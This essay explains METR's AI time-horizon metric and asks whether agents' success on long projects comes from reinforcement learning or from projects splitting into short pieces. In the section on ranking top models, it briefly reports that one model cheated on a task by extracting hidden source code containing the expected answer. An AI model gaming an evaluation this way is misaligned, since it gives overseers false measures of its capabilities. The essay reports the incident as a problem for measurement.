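# Task Decomposability and Reinforcement Learning as Explanations of AI Success on Long Tasks

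## What the time horizon measures and what needs explaining

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It runs commands, reads the output and chooses its next step. In 2026, agents completed some software projects that would take a skilled person weeks or months. That year, by the best-known measurement, the longest software tasks agents could handle were between a few hours and about a day. There are two main explanations for the agents' success on the longer projects. One is that reinforcement learning, a training method, has made models better at long tasks in general. The other is that the projects split into pieces short enough for models to manage already.

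METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

### Agents, scaffolds and rollouts

A model by itself only turns text into more text. The *scaffold* is the software around it that gives it tools, stores its notes and sometimes splits up its work and starts more copies of the model. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. METR always tests the two together, with scaffolds that range from a simple loop called ReAct to commercial coding products such as Claude Code and Codex. A time horizon therefore measures a particular combination of model and scaffold, and a better scaffold can raise it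 without any change to the model.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the instructions to the final submission. A program often assigns the reward. For example, a developer might give the model broken software to repair, collect a few dozen rollouts, run the same tests on each result, and shift the model towards what it did in the rollouts that passed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, RL has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

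### From timed people to a curve

METR first measures how long tasks take people. For the original paper, its staff assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed professionals with about five years of experience on them. The shortest tasks were single steps that took seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. Speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips took eight hours, and the longest tasks took about 30 hours.

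A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. Where METR has no usable times, an expert estimates the length. METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of these tasks have lengths estimated by experts.

The agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the logarithm of task length rises, and it looks for the curve of that shape that best fits the passes and fails. With *t* for the length of the task, *h* for the 50% horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve, the formula comes to:

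probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Take an invented agent with *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 1. The formula gives these predictions:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The agent's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If the curve were flatter, with *β* = 0.8, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to about 42 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so an agent that sometimes completes day-long tasks may still be unreliable on hour-long ones.

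### What the number does not mean

The time horizon is the amount of *serial* human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. One of the paper's main authors gave this definition in a post for METR nine months after the paper appeared, to correct the common belief that the horizon is how long an AI can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a task that takes a person four hours in less than one. We also can't infer an agent's horizon from the fact that it ran for a week.

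An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is therefore only part of what makes a task hard. Difficulty also rises unevenly with length. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model that moves from 3 minutes to 30 has made a much smaller advance than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, although both have multiplied their horizon by ten.

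The hours also reflect how long a task takes a newcomer, because METR's human testers know the field but not the particular project. In a side experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues than the code's maintainers did. Comparing a horizon with a claim that some project "would take a person three months" therefore requires knowing whether that person is already familiar with the project.

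The result also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR's follow-up work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that relies on vision. Within software, agents do worse on "messier" tasks, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to search for the relevant information. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* seems to go too far in concluding, from the unrealistic tasks and the small, unrepresentative sample of human testers, that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. If the testers are uniformly too slow or too fast, the error changes every model's horizon by a similar factor and leaves the growth rate mostly unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the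 usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test for one possible bias, that METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which could affect the trend.

### The rule against strings of short tasks

METR wants each of its long tasks to be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. By this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few hidden sentences does not qualify as a long task either, because many people could each search part of the text. A ten-hour task also should not be ten one-hour tasks in a row. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

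The word "trivially" matters in METR's rule because many projects can be divided only after someone has designed the parts and settled how they connect, and the rule does not obviously exclude these. The formula has no term for decomposability either, so two eight-hour tasks count the same in the fit even if four people could split one and finish it in an afternoon while the other has to be done by one person. The original tasks were also fairly self-contained and never required an agent to work with other agents, a limitation that Kwa and colleagues stated and that Witkin quotes against them.

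### Current figures and why the top models are hard to rank

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues estimate the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Growth may have sped up, as the doubling time for models from 2024 alone was 143 days. When METR (2026) recomputed the series on the enlarged suite, most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals, and the trend differed slightly.

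Estimates of individual models' time horizons are far less certain than the trend across models. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the end of 2025, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and does not take the central figure literally.

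The interval is so wide because METR needs failures as well as successes to estimate a model's horizon. The horizon lies between the tasks the model mostly passes and the tasks it mostly fails. No task in the suite exceeds 30 hours, and once a model passes some of the longest ones, few tasks are left that can set an upper limit. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 from about fourteen and a half hours to eight or twenty (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

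A March 2026 research note from METR gives more examples of this fragility. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes a few machine-learning problems on which it did very well. Surprisingly, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed also lowers the model's 50% horizon, from 12 hours to 9. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

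Stronger models have made this worse. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. For instance, the model had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task. This suite cannot rank two models that both pass most of the long tasks, or that pass them by disputed means.

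The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if an experienced programmer could spare the month. METR still took a step in this direction in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When asked to design new evaluations for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The human times for the much longer tasks are estimates, which are noisier than timings. In METR's March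 analysis, 80% of such estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt.

### Two explanations for the large projects

Sixty-six hours is more than eight working days, so the interval for Opus 4.6 does not exclude a horizon of over a week. Evidence from ordinary work suggests a shorter one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He may be right about the messiness of real work, but part of the difference could come from whose time is counted. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know the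 company's code, and a task that takes them three hours could take a newcomer fifteen or more.

Completed projects of weeks or months are surprising given any of these figures, but not impossible. METR's numbers for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of little more than an hour, so the curve of success rate against task length is very flat. Extending that curve to a month of work (167 hours) gives a success rate of roughly one in six, though no data support the curve at that length. A few successes selected from many attempts would be consistent with a twelve-hour horizon. These projects need explaining to the extent that agents complete them more reliably than that.

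The *training explanation* is that RL has taught models to remember the goal during a long task, notice when something has failed and try another way. If so, they should have improved on long tasks of every kind, including those that cannot be split into smaller ones. Kwa and colleagues' review of failed runs offers some evidence of this behaviour. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. However, failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, though o1's failures came on harder tasks. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of RL on either change.

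The *decomposition explanation* attributes success on long projects to how the projects divide into smaller jobs. Five hundred hours of programming may consist of several hundred jobs of an hour or two, each with its own tests. A scaffold can store the plan and assign the jobs, so that each one is short enough for the model to have done before. In that case, the total length of a completed project mainly reflects how much computing somebody was willing to pay for, and models should still fail at equally long tasks that cannot be divided.

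The explanations are compatible. RL may make a model good at dividing work and checking the pieces, in which case some of the gain would appear only when an RL-trained model works on a divisible task.

A forecaster needs to know how much weight each explanation deserves, because that determines whether the large projects belong on METR's chart at all. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate that models will reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the training explanation is right, the projects of 2026 are ahead of that forecast, and growth is probably faster than exponential. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing only the parameter that governs faster-than-exponential growth can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, according to the METR post. If the decomposition explanation is right, the projects give no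 reason to expect faster growth, and month-long tasks that can't be divided up are about as far off as they seemed before.

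## What it means for a task to be decomposable

If the decomposition explanation is right, agents should finish large projects that divide into short jobs and fail at equally long ones that don't. Testing this requires deciding in advance which projects divide. Nearly all of them do if spending is unlimited and a worse result is acceptable. For example, a hundred people could write a novel by writing four pages each.

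A *decomposable task* is one that workers can finish by each doing a short piece while knowing little about the rest, with a tolerable amount of extra work. "Short", "little" and "tolerable" are matters of degree, so decomposability is too, and a good test should quantify it.

### Strong links inside the parts, weak links between them

In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not negligible. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate fairly well, but only thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, so heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Predicting a cubicle's temperature an hour from now doesn't require any information about the other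 rooms. Predicting it a week from now does, but one average temperature per room is enough.

A well-designed program has a similar structure. In an online shop, the programmer who writes the payment code makes hundreds of small decisions that affect only payments. She needs to know only one or two things about the warehouse code, such as how to find out whether an item is in stock. Programmers call an agreed point of contact like this an *interface*, and it plays the role of Simon's average temperature. The parts are still linked, though. If the shop starts to allow partial refunds, somebody has to work out how they affect the stock count, and the existing interface may not cover that.

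Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. One assembles each thousand-part watch in a single run, and it falls apart whenever he puts it down. The other builds stable units of about ten parts and joins them into larger units, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. Replacing a worker halfway through a task is an interruption of this kind, because the new worker can use only what the first one put into finished code or clear notes.

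### Replacing the worker

The simplest test of whether a task is decomposable is to imagine replacing the worker partway through. A commenter under Thane Ruthenis's *A bear case*, a sceptical 2025 post about the future of language models, called some long tasks "tag-team-able". On such a task, an employer could fire Alice at any moment and hire Bob, a smart generalist who knows nothing about the project, and Bob would carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice or a look at her notes.

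The commenter expected future models to manage such long tasks. They expected models to have much more trouble with tasks where the worker accumulates many interconnected facts about one project, such as who is responsible for what and why the software is structured as it is. These facts aren't on the internet, so the model can't have learned them in training, and they have to fit into its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. The commenter thought people are worse than models at absorbing such detail in the first seconds and minutes, but keep getting better at it for months.

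Ruthenis asked in reply how many real tasks are this clean. A task may also look clean only in hindsight. Alice has to choose what to write down before she knows what Bob will need, and choosing well may take the deep understanding that the notes were meant to replace.

### Limiting each worker's time

The replacement test gives a yes-or-no answer, but another test gives a number. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research argued in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that agents can often complete very large software engineering (SWE) jobs if the results are easy and cheap to check. A commenter on the post on the forum LessWrong proposed a different way to measure such achievements. Suppose there is an unlimited supply of skilled people, but each may spend only T hours on the project before leaving for good. The measure is the smallest T that would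 still allow them to finish it.

Greenblatt objected to the unlimited supply of labour. The AI runs he had in mind cost between 1% and 100% of what the human labour would cost, and he wanted a comparison with a similar restriction. Truly unlimited labour can also make the test's results silly, since a vast crowd could complete some tasks by having each person try one thing at random and record the result. He suggested capping total labour at about 100 times what the task would normally require.

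With a cap, the test defines a *decomposed horizon*, the shortest time per worker at which a relay of people could still match the AI's result within the cap. Suppose an agent completes a project that would take one person 1,000 hours. If people with a week each could have matched the result, but people with less time could not, the agent's decomposed horizon on that project is one week. The commenter guessed that this horizon is a few days or a week for the projects in Greenblatt's post, not months or a year. Greenblatt thought this reasonably likely.

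Greenblatt pointed out that an AI with a decomposed horizon of a week could speed up AI research a lot, while an ordinary time horizon of a week would matter much less. The decomposed horizon covers projects of any size that a relay of one-week workers could finish within the cap, not just tasks that take about a week.

### What a handoff costs

How short the stints can get depends mostly on the *handoff cost*, the time a new worker spends learning the state of a task before adding anything to it. Take a project that one person could finish in 1,000 hours, and suppose every newcomer needs 8 hours to read in. Someone with a stint of T hours then adds T − 8 hours of progress, so:

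total labour = 1,000 × T / (T − 8)

| Stint per worker | Progress per worker | Workers needed | Total labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 32 hours | about 31 | 1,250 hours |
| 20 hours | 12 hours | about 83 | about 1,670 hours |
| 10 hours | 2 hours | 500 | 5,000 hours |
| 8 hours | none | no number is enough | the project never ends |

Greenblatt's cap makes little difference here. If total labour can reach 100 times the normal amount, the shortest stint is 8 hours and 5 minutes. Lowering the cap to twice the normal amount raises this to 16 hours. However high the cap, a stint must be longer than the time a handoff takes.

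The model's constant handoff cost is an important simplification, because the cost usually grows with the project. Suppose it rises steadily from nothing at the start to 16 hours at the end, which keeps the average at 8. A relay with 40-hour stints is barely affected and finishes after roughly 1,280 hours of labour. A relay with 10-hour stints completes 625 hours' worth of the work and then makes no further progress, because reading in takes up the whole stint. Its progress slows well before that, from almost 10 hours per stint at the start to only 2 at the project's halfway point. Near-decomposability keeps the cost from growing like this, because a newcomer has to learn only one part and its interfaces, however large the whole becomes.

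*My AI predictions for 2027* describes a thought experiment with extremely short stints of work. A person has to solve a deep problem but loses all memory of it every ten seconds, and can leave only one written word for the next stint. Once perhaps forty words had accumulated, reading them would take the full ten seconds. The words also wouldn't convey which approaches had seemed promising and which had led nowhere.

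### Comparing a team with one person

Cotra describes another measure in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR's chart uses *solo time*, the working time one skilled person needs to complete a task alone. Her colleague at METR suggested that *team time*, the calendar time a large, well-run team needs, may be a better guide to a task's intrinsic difficulty. If one person needs a month for something a good team finishes in two days, most of the month reflects the quantity of work. Cotra says the two measures have been very similar for the fairly short tasks in METR's suite, but could soon diverge quickly.

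To estimate how long a team will take, *Resources, Effort, and Duration*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, starts by dividing the solo time by the number of people, but it warns that doubling the workers does not necessarily halve the duration. Suppose our 1,000-hour project consists of 40 hours of design, ninety independent modules of 10 hours each, and 60 hours of fitting the modules together. If one person does the design and the final assembly, thirty people sharing the modules need 130 hours in all, and ninety people need 110. Adding more people helps only if they can split a module or the design. These totals exclude the time people spend talking to each other, and ninety people form 4,005 pairs.

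Team time and the decomposed horizon can differ. For example, moving an old database through fifty versions of its software might take 20 hours per version, with each conversion having to finish before the next can begin. A large team would save almost no time, so team time is close to the full 1,000 hours. But a relay of people working three or four days each could easily do the job if they kept good records. The length of each stint seems to matter more for explaining what AI agents can do, because a sequence of short steps never requires an agent to sustain a long piece of work.

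### Why longer projects may divide more easily

Cotra argues in the same post that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Her one-hour example is debugging a failing test. It would go badly if one person added a print statement, another read the error message and a third changed the line of code, because the right next step depends on everything that came before and on the exact state of the code. A simple browser game, which takes about eight hours, has recognisable parts, but they depend on each other. The rules of the game depend on how the graphics work, and whoever handles the player's input ends up changing the main loop, so one person would probably finish it fastest.

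In a month-long project, by contrast, different people can build the checkout and the inventory screen of a shop, and even someone working alone may benefit from writing a design document or a list of tasks. When a project needs several years of labour, teams nearly always can and should break it into milestones.

On this view, very few tasks are intrinsically a year long. Cotra compares big software projects to a school mathematics test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. Her possible exception is work on a single hard conjecture, where a mathematician struggles for a year before the breakthrough. In the extreme version of the argument, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Some would be managers who spend their working week dividing up the project, and others would do the pieces.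 With good records, no single agent would have to understand the whole project.

A commenter on the Redwood Research blog puts the threshold much lower, tentatively guessing that most tasks would divide into 8-hour ones. The difference matters because each new worker has to catch up on the earlier work. If that takes 8 hours, it uses a tenth of an 80-hour stint but all of an 8-hour one.

Everyday experience with teams supports the argument less than it seems to. A programmer on a year-long project usually stays for much of the year. She writes one part of the software, but she also learns how the other parts work and can ask the people who wrote them. This is evidence that the project can be divided among people who each have months of context, but we don't yet know whether strangers with a week each could do it. There is probably also a selection effect. Companies mostly take on large projects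 they know how to staff, so year-long tasks that can't be divided rarely appear among the examples.

Cotra doesn't think the extreme version will fully work either. She says that even when a project tracks its goals formally, it helps a lot if everyone involved intuitively understands the bigger picture, which the written job descriptions never quite capture. But she thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for a large class of software projects.

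### The work of finding the split

The reader on the Redwood Research blog also asked what would be left for a human to do when a complex, week-long task gets stuck, if agents can do every eight-hour piece of it.

To divide a long task, a human would first have to find the pieces. Cotra guesses that it might take two months to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people with no overview to carry it out. The extra two months would be bearable, but the planning is a single long stretch of thought about how everything fits together. Unless the planning can also be divided, someone has to be capable of a two-month task, so an agent that can only do week-long tasks couldn't write the plan, even though it could carry it out.

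John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has made a general version of this objection. He criticizes an imaginary bureaucracy from alignment theory, in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who pass on smaller parts. He argues that *problem factorization*, finding parts whose solutions add up to a solution of the whole, is itself hard and is an afterthought in such schemes. The online shop shows why he may be right. Much of the thinking the project needs goes into deciding where the payment code and the stock code should meet, because the designer already has to foresee refunds, cancelled orders and items that sell out while a customer is paying.

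In the discussion of *A bear case*, one participant defended bureaucracies, saying that they keep modern economies running and that their successes rarely make the news. Another replied that bureaucracies work partly because their members can ignore an arbitrary division of labour and do whatever is useful. If so, human organisations are only weak evidence for what a large group of agents could do, unless the agents can also notice a bad division of labour and fix it.

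The objection is stronger for some projects than for others, because the task is sometimes already split up before the agents start. Cotra mentions agents that ported a giant game. Someone else had worked out the game's parts and interfaces years earlier. In other cases, a person writes the plan and gives it to the agents. A fair relay test would then give the human workers the same plan, and the two months of planning should not count as the AI's work.

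### Written notes in place of memory

The best reply to the objection is that AIs may need a clean split much less than people do. In the thread under his post, Greenblatt wrote that AIs are already extremely good, compared with humans, at understanding a complicated situation if it is written down reasonably clearly. He thought they may soon become especially good at leaving notes for other copies of themselves as well. Cotra adds that AIs are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could document and track tasks far more thoroughly than any human team would tolerate.

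If an agent needs only 15 minutes to read in, a relay of two-hour stints finishes the 1,000-hour project with about 1,140 hours of labour. Human workers with two hours each would never finish it, because they need 8 hours to read in. A decomposed horizon of 40 hours refers to human stints, so it may overstate how long the agent retained any information. Greenblatt concedes that the comparison with human relays becomes more doubtful as AIs get better at this kind of work, although he expects tasks that divide easily for people to remain relatively easier for AIs too.

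Handoffs have drawbacks for agents too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that compressing the earlier part of a long session to make room for more was not enough with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its engineers had to restart the model with an empty context window and give it an account of the work so far. This solved the problem, but it made the scaffold more complicated, used more text and slowed every run.

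Notes also can't replace every kind of learning. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* distinguishes information, which a database can store, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about a subject. It argues that no system of scratchpads could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old needs to become a world expert. For the same reason, the author doubts that a model could build on a wholly new science just from having the textbook in its context window. A reader objected that a system which keeps recording facts and using them is learning in any ordinary sense of the word.

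The reader's point seems to be enough for most software projects. A programmer who joins one has to learn how its system works, but the system usually relies on established methods, and good notes can describe it. The author's argument is stronger for research, where a later stage may depend on concepts that nobody had at the start.

### Parallel, well specified and self-checkable tasks

Many large software projects are decomposable and also have other convenient properties that are easy to confuse with decomposability. Each example below has one of the four properties and largely lacks the other three.

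| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable | Workers can each do a short piece and know little of the rest | Moderating a small online forum for a year |
| Parallel | Several people can work on different parts at the same time | Studying family life in twelve remote villages |
| Well specified | The instructions settle what counts as success | Designing a cipher that nobody will break for twenty years |
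| Self-checkable | The worker can cheaply and reliably test progress along the way | Mastering a strange video game that shows a score but has no instructions |

A new forum moderator can take over after reading the recent log. But December's moderating has to wait until December, "a good discussion" is a vague goal, and there is no quick test of whether the forum has improved. In the villages, twelve researchers can work at once, but each needs months to win people's trust and couldn't pass that trust on to a replacement through notes.

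The cipher has an exact criterion of success, but only time will show whether it has been met. The work is also hard to divide, because a change to one step can weaken all the others. In the video game, the player can follow the score at every moment, though nobody has explained the goal. The game is hard to divide between players because much of what a player learns is a feel for it that is difficult to write down, and one player can't start from a point that another hasn't reached yet.

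Real tasks usually have some of these properties and lack others. Debugging one failing test is well specified and self-checkable, but Cotra argued that it still can't be divided into parts. In describing how its benchmarks differ from real work, METR likewise lists the amount of context a task requires separately from how well defined it is. A task can have perfect instructions and still require months of familiarity with one company's code.

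Greenblatt defined his class of massive tasks by how easy and cheap they are to check and by how little new thinking they require. Neither condition guarantees that a task can be divided, but his longest examples seem to be divisible. The commenter who proposed the limited stints thought the agents succeeded on these examples mainly because the work could be divided, and less because developers can use RL on tasks that are cheap to check. The commenter expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to delegate to a giant team of people with little context.

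## What reinforcement learning can add on long tasks

Whether the agents succeeded more because the work was divisible or because of RL depends on which abilities RL may have improved. RL could plausibly strengthen at least five, and some would help much less than others on a task that can't be divided.

### Five abilities that training might improve

Two jobs might each take a person a week. In the first, an agent translates 300 small functions from one programming language to another, and each function has its own tests. In the second, the agent looks for a bug that corrupts one customer order a day, and each new clue changes what the earlier clues mean.

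RL might make each step more accurate. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor, an AI code editor company, describes training its coding model Composer 2. He says the model learns during RL to call its tools properly, find its way around its environment and write correct code. Both jobs need these skills, so the gain should carry over to indivisible tasks. It may be smaller in the fault hunt, though, where getting a step right can depend on something the agent read two days earlier.

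Choosing and ordering the steps matters a great deal in the fault hunt but hardly at all in the translation, where the functions can be translated in almost any order. Skill at making these choices should transfer only partly to other tasks, since a good plan for finding software faults may be a poor plan for anything else. *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which models run a simulated business, suggests that length isn't the only obstacle to good decisions. Even in a 50-day version of the simulation, a tenth of the usual length, every model tested ended with less cash than it started with.

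Third, reinforcement learning may help a model notice and repair its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model that sees its own earlier errors becomes more likely to make new ones. In the translation, a scaffold can avoid this by giving each function to a fresh copy of the model, but in the fault hunt the agent needs its history, including the errors. Training that helps the agent recover should therefore be at least as useful on tasks that don't divide as on tasks that do, although self-correction works best where mistakes are easy to undo.

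Long jobs also outgrow the model's context window, so RL could help by improving how a model keeps notes. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines RL with compaction, which replaces the older part of a session with a summary. For the translation, a list of finished functions may be enough. The fault hunt needs a record of half-formed suspicions, so better note-keeping probably helps less there. It is also hard to tell whether good notes are due to the model or the scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists this attribution problem among the areas where the field most needs progress.

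Persistence should carry over most widely, because an agent that gives up early fails at both jobs. But the scaffold also affects persistence. *CEO-Bench* compared a minimal scaffold with Claude Code for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and with Codex for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day in the commercial products and did worse. A long run doesn't always show useful persistence, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

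### Why long rollouts are hard to learn from

RL could in principle improve all five abilities, but long rollouts are a poor way to teach them. A Composer 2 rollout is a whole working session of about 50 turns, with a single reward at the end. If the model makes 49 good moves and one that ruins the attempt, the update discourages all 50. Working out which moves deserve the reward is the problem of *credit assignment*. Errors in credit tend to cancel over many rollouts, but only if some attempts succeed, because good moves turn up more often in successful attempts.

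On long tasks, successes can be very rare. Suppose a task has ten stages of an hour each, and the model has an even chance of completing each one. It completes the whole task once in 1,024 attempts on average. A batch of 64 rollouts has about a 6% chance of containing a success, and if every attempt runs for the full ten hours, one success takes about 10,240 hours of running time on average. If the developer can start the model at any stage and check the result of that stage, getting one success at each of the ten stages takes only about 20 hours in total.

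The developer can also lengthen the task gradually. Once the model completes each of the first nine stages 95% of the time, a 50% success rate on the tenth means it completes the whole task about 32% of the time, which is often enough to learn from.

These figures depend on the invented stages, and difficulty does not increase with length at a fixed rate. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, explains that the noise in the updates also depends on how the actions are related and on which rollouts the model produces. It mentions an experiment, RAGEN, in which agents with only one reward per episode settled into safe, repetitive behaviour. This kind of training can therefore weaken persistence as well as improve it.

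Long rollouts also go out of date before they finish. To keep its processors busy, Cursor updated Composer 2 while earlier rollouts were still running. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for the training, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that sessions might run for five to ten minutes or longer, and that a training step takes five to fifteen minutes. At that pace, a ten-minute session overlaps with one or two updates, and a week-long session would overlap with between 672 and 2,016. The model trained on the result would be quite different from the one that started the task. Li, Liu and colleagues show in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the classical bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the sequence length. The bound is therefore a hundred times looser for a sequence ten times longer, though training may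 still work without a tight bound.

### Training goes better on shortened tasks

Longer tasks usually also require harder thinking, so it is difficult to tell whether length itself causes trouble. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, separated the two by building tasks that had the same rules and reasoning and differed only in the number of actions, for example by varying the number of empty cells in Sudoku. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a summary of the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Greater length alone made its training severely unstable.

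*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that two ways of shortening tasks stabilised training and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. One was to let the model combine several moves into one action, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once. The other was to set subgoals, such as completing one three-by-three box.

WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), another summary of the study, reports that models trained on the shortened tasks, which were puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells, could also solve longer puzzles with 45. But they struggled when a puzzle needed a solving technique they hadn't met in training. If the summary is right, the models learned to apply familiar reasoning for longer, which is only part of what an unfamiliar long task requires.

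*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds long problems by chaining short ones from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, so that the answer to each is used in the next. In one chain, a babysitter's pay of $10 sets the price of a wallet at $100. The amount a girl still needs for the wallet, $5, then becomes the number of pages in a letter, and the final question asks how many pages the writer produces in a year. The model sees the whole chain at once and gets a reward only for the last answer.

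The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. For comparison, they used the same computing power to train one version only on single problems and another only on five-problem chains. The table gives the percentage of chains each version solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
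|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gradually longer chains, up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems made the model more accurate on them but barely helped with chains. Training only on the longest chains failed because too few attempts earned a reward. Gradually lengthening the chains during training nearly tripled the success rate on five-problem chains, although the model still failed on nine out of ten of them.

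Accuracy on individual problems can't explain these results. If errors were independent, the original model would have solved about 69% of pairs, but it solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains need extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values, and that RL can teach them. On chains of six to eight problems, with 128 attempts per chain, the gradually trained model still did much better than the original, which they take as proof of new abilities. That seems a little strong, since a model could have an ability but use it too rarely for it to show up in 128 attempts.

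The same numbers also suggest that a simple scaffold would help more than RL on a task that divides as neatly as this one. Suppose a program gives the original model one problem at a time and copies each answer into the next question. If the altered problems are no harder than usual, the model should solve about 39% of the five-problem chains, four times as many as the RL-trained model solves in one go.

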